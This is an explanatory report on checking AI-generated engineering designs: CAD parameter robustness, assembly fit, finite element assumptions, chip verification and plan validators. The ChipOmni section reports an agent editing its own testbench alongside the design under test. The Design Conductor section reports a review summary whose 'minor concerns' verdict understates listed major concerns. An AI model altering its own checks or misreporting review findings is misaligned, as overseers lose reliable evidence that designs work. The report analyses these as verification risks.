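The human raters also worked from drawings, and nobody has manufactured the designs, so the raters' agreement with the judge is only indirect evidence that a workshop could make the objects. Question 3 seems especially hard to answer from a drawing. If a chair 800 mm tall fills 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.8 mm, so a 0.1 mm clearance is invisible. A program could measure that clearance directly in the CAD file.

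### Parameter changes

Engineers often resize a part after someone has checked it. A CAD program makes this easy, but a program that produces a correct part at the original size can produce a faulty one at other sizes.

CADEngBench tests a designed part by changing one parameter and rebuilding the part. One generated program had a parameter for the radius of a flange, the flat rim that bolts a part to its neighbour. Changing it should have affected only the flange, but it also resized the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. Checking the part at only one size could miss this mistake. At the smallest flange radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals (MPa), compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference part. Both stresses are tiny for aluminium, so this part would not have broken. The same mistake could matter in a heavily loaded part.

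Another program produced a part that passed every check at its original size, but the program's parameter for the size of a chamfer, a bevelled edge, did nothing. The evaluator tried six values and got exactly the same solid each time.

In 22 of 435 strength comparisons (5%), the verdict at another size differed from the verdict at the default size. This may understate the problem, since only 18 parts had results at all seven sizes.

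Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a harder version of this test. It received the finished geometry of 11 parts and assemblies, without the steps used to create them, and had to rebuild each as an editable model. Six of the 11 rebuilt models contained only valid solids. The team changed ten dimensions in each of those six, one at a time, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. In four of the models, all ten changes worked.

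The failures included these two:

- The team reduced a flange's diameter from 146 to 73 mm. The mounting holes stayed where they were, which was now outside the flange, so they disappeared.
- The team increased the depth of a housing from 36 to 54 mm, and the new material closed a hole.

Halving a flange is a drastic change, and an engineer would expect to rearrange the bolt holes. Instead, the holes disappeared, leaving a flange that looked normal but could not be bolted down.

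A close match to the original shape did not predict whether a model would survive changes. The housing that lost its hole differed from the original surface by about 0.06 mm on average but failed six of ten changes, while a shaft that differed by 0.53 mm passed all ten. Similarity scores measure the shape at one size and don't show which dimensions depend on which.

Eleven models are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 69%.

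### Fit between parts

Overlapping parts are a common fault in generated assemblies. In MUSE, every file that Claude Opus 4.7's programs produced had closed surfaces, but about a fifth contained parts that occupied the same space.

Zou and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra engineering drawings of three assemblies and asked it to model the parts separately:

| Assembly | Valid parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
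| Sliding mechanism, 4 parts | All | Fits together |
| Vise, 11 parts | All | Some parts overlap |
| Six-cylinder engine, 28 parts | 25 | Cannot be assembled, because holes for pipes and alignment are missing |

Every part of the vise was a valid solid, but some had the wrong dimensions, so they overlapped when the team put them together. In the engine drawings, a 6 mm dimension appeared upside down. GPT-6 Astra read it as 9 and made the head of a fastener 50% too thick. A person might make the same mistake, but could have caught it by comparing the head with the 8 mm radius of the shaft beside it.

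Three assemblies are enough to show that such faults occur, but too few to give a good estimate of how often. Results also vary between runs. GPT-6 Astra left two small holes out of a simple bracket when it had the full drawing, but included them in a separate run in which the team had deleted most of the dimensions.

Parts that fit on screen may not fit after manufacture, because every process is slightly inaccurate. Suppose a CAD model has a pin 10.0 mm in diameter in a 10.2 mm hole, which leaves a clearance of 0.2 mm. If a workshop makes both to within ±0.05 mm, the clearance will be between 0.1 and 0.3 mm, and the pin will always go in. If a 3D printer makes both to within ±0.2 mm, the clearance will range from −0.2 to 0.6 mm. Some pins will be too big for their holes, and others will rattle. A fit check should use both the sizes in the model and the worst combination of sizes that the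 process allows.

### Faults outside the list of requirements

GPT-6 Astra did best with written descriptions. Zou and colleagues tested it on 12, six of a shape and six of a function. All 12 designs met every requirement on the team's lists, and 11 passed the validity check. The model could inspect and revise its own work, and took from 23 minutes to over three hours per design.

However, closer inspection found faults that the lists didn't cover:

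- In an impeller, the rotating part of a pump, a gap separated the upper part of the main blades from the hub. The design met all ten listed requirements.
- In a robot gripper, the small gear that drives the fingers sat loosely on the motor shaft, with a clearance of 0.1 mm and no screw to hold it. The motor could spin without closing the gripper. The design met all twelve requirements, and all 47 of its parts were valid.

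The gripper's list covered the parts' shapes and positions, but presumably nobody thought to add that the motor should be attached to the gear it turns. The previous section described this problem of missing rules.

An electric helicopter, which the team used as an extra stress test, had a similar fault. The links that control the angle of the rotor blades were not connected to the plate that moves them, so a pilot could not have steered the helicopter. This time the list included flight control, and the check against it caught the fault. The validity check alone would have found only a defective cover, since 187 of the 188 solids were valid.

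The perfect score also comes from only 12 cases. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%.

Simulating a mechanism's motion can expose some of these omissions, because a loose gear fails to move what it should. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set models 46 mechanism-design tasks, ranging from clamps to mechanical alarm clocks. Its system simulates a complete cycle of operation and tells the designing model which functions failed and the forces and positions recorded. With this testing, GPT-6 Astra produced working mechanisms for 22 of the 46 tasks, up from 8 without it. Four current models, including GPT-6 Astra, solved 34 tasks between them. All four did worst on mechanisms that depend on parts touching, gripping, sliding or releasing.

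To save time, the simulator can replace the contact between two gears with a formula that turns one shaft when the other turns. The simulation would then miss a jam caused by badly shaped teeth, although a separate check tests the original geometry for collisions at a sample of positions. It would also miss the gripper's loose gear if whoever set up the simulation had declared the gear and the shaft to be connected. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own.

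### Strength of a bracket by hand

The bracket's load tends to bend it, and the stress is highest where the bar meets the wall. For a bar with a rectangular cross-section, the maximum is

stress = 6FL / (bh²)

where F is the force at the tip, L the length, b the width and h the thickness. With F = 200 N, L = 100 mm, b = 20 mm and h = 5 mm,

stress = (6 × 200 × 100) / (20 × 5²) = 120,000 / 500 = 240 MPa

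A common aluminium alloy, 6061-T6, starts to bend permanently at a stress of about 276 MPa, its *yield strength*. The *safety factor* is the yield strength divided by the stress in the part, here 276/240 = 1.15. Suppose the specification requires at least 1.5.

| Thickness | Maximum stress | Safety factor | Verdict at 1.5 | Sag at the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 240 MPa | 1.15 | Fail | 4.6 mm |
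| 6 mm | 167 MPa | 1.66 | Pass | 2.6 mm |

Both brackets satisfy every check up to this point, and they look so alike that a reviewer could not tell from a picture which one passes the stress check. A program can determine this with one line of arithmetic. One extra millimetre of thickness reduces the stress by almost a third because the formula divides by the square of the thickness.

Whether the bracket passes also depends on the safety factor required. *Physics-in-the-Loop* aims for a safety factor between 2.0 and 5.0, which it describes as engineering practice. By that standard, the 6 mm bracket fails too, because the bar would need to be about 6.6 to 10.4 mm thick. The upper limit rules out parts that waste material.

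A bracket that is strong enough can still bend too far. The last column of the table uses the standard formula for sag, 4FL³/(Ebh³), where E is the stiffness of aluminium, about 70,000 MPa. If a shelf on the bracket may drop by at most 2 mm, neither version is acceptable.

### Finite element analysis

The hand formula assumes a plain bar. Suppose the 6 mm bracket has a 5 mm screw hole close to the wall. Only 15 mm of its width is left there, so the stress rises to about 222 MPa and the safety factor falls to 1.24. The stress at the edge of the hole is higher still, and the formula doesn't predict it.

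For such shapes, engineers use *finite element analysis* (FEA), which divides the part into a mesh of small elements and calculates how each one deforms. Someone has to specify the part's material, where it is held, and the loads on it. To improve designs, some projects also return the results to a language model, as in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), or use them as a training reward, as in *PhyCAD* (2026).

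CADEngBench runs finite element analysis (FEA) on up to 164 of its parts. It assumes aluminium with a yield strength of 250 MPa and requires a safety factor of 2, so the stress must not exceed 125 MPa. The part must not deform by more than 2% of its size. For parts with a load on one surface, the stress, deformation and overall flexibility must also be within a factor of 1.25 of the reference part's values.

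There were 1,809 attempts, counting each model, part and size separately. The FEA program failed in only 5. Another 573 stopped before that step because the software couldn't mesh the part or find the surfaces to hold and load. In 554, the calculation finished but the part violated a limit or behaved differently from the reference, so a completed calculation is weak evidence that a part is sound.

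But a part can fail this test without being weak. If the reference were the 5 mm bracket, the 6 mm version would fail because its stress is only 69% of the reference value, below the 80% minimum. This rule makes sense in a benchmark about reproducing a known part, but a team checking a new design should drop the comparison and use only the absolute limits.

How the checker summarises the stress matters too. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the calculated stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, so the highest value in the model can be meaningless. CADEngBench therefore uses the 95th percentile of the stresses at the mesh points and ignores the top 5%. In a bending bar, however, the highest stresses are real and occupy little space. The share of the bar in which the stress exceeds a fraction s of the maximum is

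1 − s + s ln s

which is 5% when s is about 0.70. If the mesh points are evenly spread, the 95th percentile for the 5 mm bracket is therefore about 168 MPa instead of 240. Its safety factor appears to be 1.64, and a bracket that should fail passes. *PhyCAD* uses the 99th percentile by volume, which would give about 207 MPa and a factor of 1.33, so the bracket would correctly fail. A safer approach is to exclude only the points around known sharp corners and use the true maximum everywhere else.

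### The assumptions behind a strength calculation

Engineers can check an FEA calculation by repeating it with another method. Luo and colleagues did this for 47 everyday objects and machine parts. The calculated movements typically differed by about 5 to 7% at the default resolution and about 3% at a finer one, with larger differences for objects with thin walls or narrow gaps. Stress depends on how sharply the movement changes from point to point, and the results differed more on this, typically by 16 to 19% at the default resolution and about 8% at the finer one. The 6 mm bracket's safety factor would fall below 1.5 if its stress were 10.4% higher, so a pass this narrow needs to be checked with a fine mesh.

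The choice of loads and supports has no comparable test. In MechFoundry, an AI agent receives a few words, such as "a park bench", and decides how people use the object, where it is supported, what loads act on it and what it is made of. For the bench, it fixed the four feet and loaded the seat and the backrest. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and completed 50 objects, which took 6.5 minutes on average and cost about $1.30 each.

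Two panels of language models then graded the results, one using Claude Fable 5.1 and the other GPT-6 Astra. Cohen's kappa between the panels was 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Both panels gave high grades to the supports and loads for 24 of the 50 objects, and to the materials for 19. Most of the problems with materials involved objects with soft parts. Because the panels agreed so little, the grades are poor evidence about any single object. Human engineers did not grade the same cases, so it is unclear how much they would disagree.

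Errors in these assumptions can easily outweigh errors in the calculation. Suppose someone hangs the load from a hook that extends 30 mm beyond the end of the 6 mm bracket. This increases the effective length to 130 mm, raises the stress by 30% to 217 MPa, and lowers the safety factor from 1.66 to 1.27. The bracket would still pass an FEA that puts the load at 100 mm, however fine the mesh. The specification should therefore state the loads, supports and material, and a person who knows how the part will be used should approve them before anyone runs the analysis.

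CADEngBench's strength test covers steady loads on isolated parts, so other conditions need a different kind of analysis. Singh and colleagues list buckling, heat and contact between parts among its omissions. The test also doesn't cover *fatigue*, in which repeated loading cracks a part at a stress far below its yield strength.

If the 6 mm bracket holds a vibrating machine that pushes its tip up and down with 200 N, the stress at the wall swings between +167 and −167 MPa. Handbooks give 6061-T6 a fatigue strength of about 97 MPa for 500 million such cycles. The bracket that passed with a safety factor of 1.66 would probably crack long before reaching that many. To keep the stress below 97 MPa, the bar would have to be about 7.9 mm thick, even with no safety margin.

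## Testing whether a design does what was asked

A processor has to run any program it is given. The design rule check and the comparison with the schematic can't test this, so chip designers also use *functional verification*, which tests what a design does. They mostly test the *RTL* (register-transfer level) code, a description of the circuit's behaviour that software later turns into gates.

### Reference models

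A test is useful only if someone knows the right answer. Engineers often get it from a *reference model*, an independent description of correct behaviour. They run the same program or data through both the model and a simulation of the design, then compare the results. Spike, for example, is a widely used reference model for RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor executes.

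A faulty design can pass if the reference model is wrong. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated systems often have a language model write the reference model. If the same system also writes the design, one misunderstanding about rounding can end up in both, and the results will agree. This is less likely with Spike, because other people wrote it for other purposes.

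### Why nobody can simulate every input

A multiplier for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million computers, each testing a billion pairs per second, would need about 10¹⁶ years to try them all, which is more than 700,000 times the age of the universe. Testing a whole processor this way would take even longer, because its behaviour also depends on the instructions that came before.

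Engineers therefore test a sample. If a bug affects a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that N random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If a bug affects one input in a million, a million random tests will miss it 37% of the time. Real bugs can be much rarer. The division fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994 and cost the company $475 million, affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A million random tests would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it. So engineers also test inputs where they expect trouble, such as zero, the largest possible value, and numbers on either side of a rounding boundary.

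### Coverage

*Coverage* measures how much of the design the tests exercised:

- **Line coverage** is the share of lines of code that ran.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of alternatives that ran, such as the "if" and "else" sides of a condition.
- **Functional coverage** is the share of situations on a list that engineers wrote, for example a multiplication followed at once by an instruction that needs its result.

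Borowczak says in a university lecture, *Day 14 · Advanced Verification & Road Ahead*, that leading chip companies require 100% code coverage and at least 98% functional coverage before tape-out.

A design can reach full code coverage and still be wrong. Suppose an adder's only line of code computes a OR b, bit by bit, instead of a + b. The test 1 + 2 runs that line and correctly gets 3, because 01 and 10 have no 1 in the same position. Coverage is 100% and the test passes, but 1 + 1 would give 1. Low coverage is easier to interpret, because tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run.

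AgentDV uses coverage to guide a language model that writes tests. The system first builds standard tests from the design's register map, the official list of addresses through which software controls the circuit, so that the model can't invent addresses or expected values. The model then adds tests for particular features. For up to five rounds, the system measures coverage and asks the model for another test aimed at code that hasn't run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each design took about 150 seconds and cost about $0.11. Across nine designs, the tests averaged 74.5% line coverage and 88.4% branch coverage.

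| Design | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Share of runnable tests that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Timer | 97.7% | 100% | 91% |
| Small AES encryption block | 37.0% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Small HMAC block (message authentication) | 61.3% | 93.3% | 36% |

The encryption block's results are the most misleading. All its tests passed and covered 93% of the branches, but they mainly read and wrote its control registers. To run a complete encryption, a test must load a key, load the text, start the engine, wait and read the result. AgentDV doesn't generate such sequences, so a block that encrypted everything wrongly could have passed.

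The last column measures false alarms. Goli and colleagues ran the tests on designs they treated as correct, so when a test failed, the test itself was probably wrong. On average, 19% of the runnable tests failed. The researchers didn't plant bugs in the designs, so the results don't show how many real bugs the tests would catch.

### Equivalence checking

Software rewrites a circuit many times to make it smaller or faster. *Equivalence checking* proves that two versions give the same output for every input. The checking program connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. A logic solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If none exists, the versions are equivalent.

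Suppose the original circuit computes a AND (b OR c), and an AI system proposes (a AND b) OR c as a replacement. When a is 1, both reduce to b OR c, so the solver can rule out a difference without trying any values of b and c. When a is 0, the original gives 0 and the replacement gives c, so the solver returns a = 0, c = 1 as a counterexample.

This kind of reasoning lets a solver cover sets of inputs too large to simulate in full, although large multipliers remain hard for general-purpose solvers. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 systems, describes equivalence as a condition for handing an optimised circuit to the next stage. But the proof shows only that the optimised circuit behaves like the original, so any bug in the original remains.

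### Formal proof of properties

Engineers can also prove that a design always satisfies a property. They write the property as an *assertion*, for example that a processor must never execute the instruction directly after a jump unless the jump leads there. A model checker, the kind of program that found the fault in the concrete schedule, then searches for a run that violates the assertion. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time or memory.

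Das, Jha and colleagues, in *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, used a model checker to accept or reject a language model's repairs. They planted bugs in a RISC-V processor, and the method repaired up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line bugs. An accepted repair satisfies the assertions the model checker tests, but it could still break something that no assertion covers.

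A set of proved assertions can leave most of a design unchecked. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent for chip design and tests the assertions the agent wrote for 83 circuits. The model checker proved 57.8% of the assertions and found counterexamples to 33.3%. When the researchers planted faults in the circuits, the assertions detected only 18.3% of the faults, compared with 10.2% for the underlying model alone.

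Proofs also depend on assumptions about the circuit's surroundings. An engineer might prove that a divider always returns the right answer, assuming that no new request arrives while it is busy. If the rest of the processor sends one anyway, the proof doesn't apply. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no run satisfies them all and the tool can "prove" any property. Engineers guard against this by having the tool find a run that meets every assumption. A proof about RTL code also assumes that signals arrive on time, which a separate timing analysis has to confirm.

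Language models have made proofs much easier to write. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that, as a result, the bottleneck is now the specification and the model of the system.

### Design Conductor's processor

The company Verkor combined several of these methods in Design Conductor, the chip-design agent it described in March 2026. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word brief for a simple RISC-V processor with a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and behaviour that matched Spike's. The agent produced several versions of the processor, with layouts, in 12 hours without human help.

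The agent worked in four stages:

1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it.
2. It wrote the RTL code for each module, along with tests for that module.
3. It ran test programs on the whole processor and compared every register write and memory access with Spike's.
4. It used timing reports to make the circuit faster and generated the layout.

The paper prints part of the review of the multiplier. A subagent traced seven scenarios by hand, one clock cycle at a time. It concluded "approve with minor concerns" in a summary that lists two major concerns and three minor ones. The printed excerpt doesn't include the major concerns. A program that read only the verdict would have approved the design without anyone looking at the major concerns.

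The comparison with Spike exposed a bug in a different part of the processor. A five-stage pipeline works on up to five instructions at once, so when it reaches a jump it has already fetched the instructions that follow. It must *flush* these, meaning discard them before they have any effect. In the test, the instruction at address 2008 (in hexadecimal) jumped to 2020, but the processor still executed the one at 200C:

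| | Register | Value written |
|---|---|---|
| Third write, according to Spike | x2 | 3224 |
| Third write by the design | x5 | 300C |

The agent worked back from this mismatch to the flush logic.

The published proposal correctly calls for a flush after every jump, but the code handled jumps incorrectly. This is why reading a proposal can't replace running the design. The bug doesn't show that the reviewer missed anything, because the review covered the multiplier, not the handling of jumps.

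Spike can reveal an error only if it shows up in a program that someone runs. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the paper doesn't report running Linux. The test programs it names are MD5 (a checksum calculation) and CoreMark (a speed benchmark).

### The clock rate and the factory

The fastest version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the goal. Krishna and colleagues stopped the agent after a certain amount of computation, so it might have come closer with more time. The CoreMark score was about that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Both figures come from software, because nobody has built the chip.

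The chip couldn't be built from this layout because the agent used ASAP7, a process kit that Arizona State University developed with the chip designer Arm for teaching and research. Its rules describe a realistic 7-nanometre process that doesn't belong to any foundry. A company that wanted the chip would have to generate a new layout with a real foundry's kit and repeat the timing and layout checks, although the paper calls the existing layout "tape-out ready". The company could keep the RTL code and the tests against Spike.

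### Design Conductor 2.0

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented four designs by a new version of the agent, which used newer language models. The four were selected from a larger set of tasks, so the paper doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

| Design | Source of correct answers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption core | An established cryptography library | Official test cases and about 100,000 random ones |
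| Adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers | A model that the agent wrote using NumPy, a Python library | 918,000 |
| Circuit that adds up data inside a network switch | Not named | About 23,000 data packets |
| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | Python versions of the algorithm | All 36 layers of one language model, with a context of 64 tokens |

The adder has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, so the agent tested at most one pair in 20 trillion. It also wrote the reference model itself, probably because the design treats extremely small numbers as zero and NumPy does not. If the agent had misunderstood that rule, the design and the model could have been wrong in the same way.

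VerTQ, which took about 80 hours, shows why it can be difficult to check a design by comparing its results with those of a Python version. The design uses lower precision in places to save hardware, so its results differ slightly from the Python version's even when it works as intended. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most came from acceptable rounding, but one came from a formula for the exponential function that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced it. A tester who ignored small differences might have missed this bug.

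The team's servers could simulate only 64 tokens of context, a few dozen words. Better equipment might allow 32,000 tokens, according to the paper. The whole-system test would have missed any fault that appears only after the first few thousand tokens.

Krishna and colleagues found that human review was now the main bottleneck. Their only remedy was to have engineers think through the main limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts.

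### Chips that exist only as files

ChipOmni took a larger RISC-V design as far as physical sign-off. Working from a written specification without human help, the agent designed a processor, added memory, a timer and connections for other devices, and produced a 5.42 mm² layout. Its routing software reduced design-rule violations from 82,385 to zero in seven passes. The layout also matched the circuit and met its timing target of 25 MHz.

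None of these sign-off checks tests what the processor computes. The evidence for that comes from simulation, which the paper describes in much less detail. The paper shows a short trace in which the processor fetches instructions and writes to registers, but a processor with a broken flush would also do both.

The agent could also change its own tests. When the input and output pins repeatedly gave the wrong values, it revised the testbench (the code that runs the tests) as well as the processor and its start-up program. These revisions may all have been right, but an agent that can edit a test can make a faulty design pass it. This is a reason to hide some tests from the agent.

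Wang and colleagues state that nobody has fabricated the chip yet. Neither Design Conductor paper reports a fabricated chip, although Krishna and colleagues did use the manufacturer's design software to fit VerTQ to an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure. In 2023, researchers at New York University submitted a small 8-bit processor written by GPT-4 to a foundry, but an engineer guided the model through the work. Agents produced the larger designs on their own, and the claim that those designs work is still based on simulation.

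### How often chips work the first time

Human teams seldom get a chip right on the first attempt. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on application-specific and other integrated circuits reported *first-silicon success*, meaning the chip needed no second manufacturing run before production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before 2024's and about 30% as the historical level.

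The fall from 14.4% to 5% is easier to interpret than the earlier one. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* reports that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so older results aren't directly comparable. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* counts 320 participants in this group, so the latest figure of 5% represents only 16 successes.

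Siemens reports that errors in logic and function remain a major cause of redesigns, along with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but its summary gives no percentages. For the 2022 survey, SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranks logic and function first, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking, and manufacturing yield.

Siemens says the survey can't establish why success has fallen. One possibility is that more failures come from interactions between parts. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can fail even when every block is correct, coverage is complete and all formal properties are proved. For example, one team's firmware might switch off a circuit to save power while another team's software still needs it. Each team's tests would pass, because neither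 team runs the other's code.

These figures make simulation results for agent-designed chips less reassuring, because experienced teams also simulate their designs thoroughly before tape-out, and nearly all of them still need another manufacturing run.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

AI systems can also write formal proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

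The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it crash. The project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input up to a size limit causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limit as 64 MB. That allows more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs, so only a proof could cover them all.

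*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes about 180 million lines of proofs that Claude wrote. A program called Rocq checks each step, so nobody has to read the proofs. People still have to read the statements that Claude proved, because Rocq can't check whether a statement is worth proving.

The statements are narrow in several ways:

- They cover crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A library that decoded every photograph as a black rectangle could satisfy them.
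- They cover 239 test programs. If none of these calls a particular function, the proofs don't cover it.
- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V and run on a model of the processor and of Linux. Most servers and laptops use other processors.

Other researchers are working on the last limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers and many laptops.

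Trying to prove that code is safe also reveals bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes, because it concerns whether the output is right. The proof was possible because the standard already defined the right output.

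### Correct implementations of a wrong brief

Simulation, equivalence checking and proof all compare a design with a description of what it should do. If the description is wrong or incomplete, a design that follows it will still pass. In its 2022 survey, Siemens named changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications among the root causes of functional flaws in chips.

When Krishna and colleagues left the limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction out of the brief for their first processor, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled jumps much more slowly. Spike could not have revealed this, because it defines only the result of each instruction, not how long a pipeline should take. Once the brief included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its tests and met the target.

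Even a long brief can contain a questionable instruction. The brief for the network-switch circuit has dozens of detailed requirements, one of which is to add numbers in a 32-bit format and then shorten each sum to 16 bits by cutting off the extra digits. This always rounds towards zero, by up to 0.8%, whereas rounding to the nearest value would halve the largest error and push some sums up and others down. The circuit is meant for training neural networks, and the engineers who train them may or may not care about the difference. Either way, a test based on the brief would pass a circuit that cuts off the digits and reject one that rounds more accurately.

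## Checking the order of actions and compliance with policy

Whether an action is possible often depends on what happened before it, unlike whether a bracket is thick enough. For example, moving the props under a slab is safe only once the slab can carry its load. A program that checks a sequence of actions therefore has to track how each step changes the situation.

### How a plan validator works

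A *plan validator* simulates a plan one action at a time. It needs a list of facts that are true at the start, a goal, and a description of each action. The description gives the action's preconditions and its effects, the facts that the action makes true or false. The validator then does the following:

1. Record the starting facts.
2. Test whether the recorded facts include every precondition of the next action. If one is missing, reject the plan and report the action and the missing fact.
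3. Otherwise, add the facts that the action makes true, delete those it makes false, and move on to the next action.
4. After the last action, test whether the recorded facts include the goal.

If S is the current set of facts, an action a is possible when S contains all of its preconditions, pre(a) ⊆ S. The action removes the facts in del(a) and adds those in add(a), so the new set is (S − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

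The invented schedule for pouring concrete has three steps: pour the third floor, move its props up a level, and pour the fourth floor. The preconditions for the last two steps come partly from OSHA's US workplace-safety rule. The rule requires employers to check the concrete's strength before removing props. It also requires them to reshore the slab (put in new props) as they remove the original ones if the slab would otherwise have to carry more than its capacity.

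| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour third floor | *props under 3* | *poured 3* | |
| Test third floor | *poured 3* | *tested 3* | |
| Move props up | *props under 3*, *tested 3* | *props under 4* | *props under 3* |
| Reshore third floor | *poured 3* | *reshored 3* | |
| Pour fourth floor | *props under 4*, *reshored 3* | *poured 4* | |

At the start, only *props under 3* is true, and the goal is *poured 4*.

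| Step in the schedule | Facts before the step | Missing precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour third floor | *props under 3* | none | Possible |
| Move props up | *props under 3*, *poured 3* | *tested 3* | Plan rejected |
| Pour fourth floor | | | Not examined |

The validator stops at the second step, so it doesn't report that the reshoring is missing too. If the planner adds only the strength test, the next run fails at the fourth-floor pour because *reshored 3* is false. With both steps added, the plan passes. Fixing one fault often reveals another, so a planner needs to run the validator again after every repair.

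A validator is very fast because it follows a single run, whereas the model checker in the earlier example searches all the runs that a system permits. Validating a plan is also much easier than finding one, because a planner may have to search an enormous number of sequences.

### PDDL, time and uncertain results

This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. Since 1998, researchers have mostly written such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A *domain file* defines the types of objects, the facts and the actions, and a *task file* gives the particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. In PDDL, moving the props looks like this:

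```
(:action move-props-up
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (props-under third) (tested third))
  :effect (and (props-under fourth)
               (not (props-under third))))
```

VAL, a widely used PDDL validator, tests whether each action can happen and whether the final state matches the goal (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, 2025). To find out whether validators can be trusted, researchers have also built one with a formal proof that its algorithm implements the definition of a valid plan. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) reports that this validator agreed with VAL on every test case and never took more than a second. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the plan file.

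Even a perfect validator can accept a bad schedule if the action descriptions are too simple. In the table above, testing the third floor always makes *tested 3* true. A crew could test the concrete an hour after pouring it, and the validator would treat the concrete as having passed.

One remedy is to include time in the model. *PDDL2.1* (2011) adds durations and quantities that change while an action is under way. An extension called PDDL+ also covers processes that continue without anyone acting, such as concrete gaining strength. With this process modeled, a validator could calculate the concrete's strength at the time of the planned test and reject a plan that schedules the test on the first day.

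This makes validation harder. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) shows that a validator for every possible PDDL+ plan would have to solve the halting problem: deciding, for any computer program, whether it ever stops. No program can do that. VAL avoids this by accepting only restricted kinds of change, mainly polynomials and some exponentials, and simulating them numerically. An engineer might therefore have to replace the strength formula with a polynomial approximation.

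Another remedy is to let the plan branch, with one path for concrete that passes the test and another for concrete that fails. Classical PDDL plans are simple sequences, so they can't branch.

### LLM-Modulo and the planners that followed

In 2024, many researchers thought language models couldn't plan and would therefore always need an external validator. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. The paper proposed that a language model should suggest plans and separate programs, called *critics*, should test them. Hard critics, such as VAL, check whether a plan is correct. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess qualities such as style. If a hard critic rejects a plan, the model receives the objections and tries again.

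With VAL's feedback, the success rate reached 82% on block-stacking puzzles within 15 rounds and 70% on delivery puzzles, but only about 10% on block-stacking puzzles with misleading names for the actions and objects. Rejecting bad plans doesn't help much if the language model never generates a good one.

Some language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner they tested. When they replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

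The argument for using a validator still holds despite this change. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check every plan. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, too many for anyone to check reliably by reading.

### SAGE: blocking a robot's impossible actions

Writing a full PDDL model takes work, but a small validator can catch many mistakes. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for simulated household robots, written in about 250 lines of Python. The validator tracks where the robot is, which object it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found one and its hand is empty, and can put something in a fridge only if the fridge is open.

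The validator works as a *gate* that blocks any action that would break one of these rules. The system then asks the language model to rewrite that part of the plan. The gate takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan and blocked 206 actions across four language models and 38 tasks.

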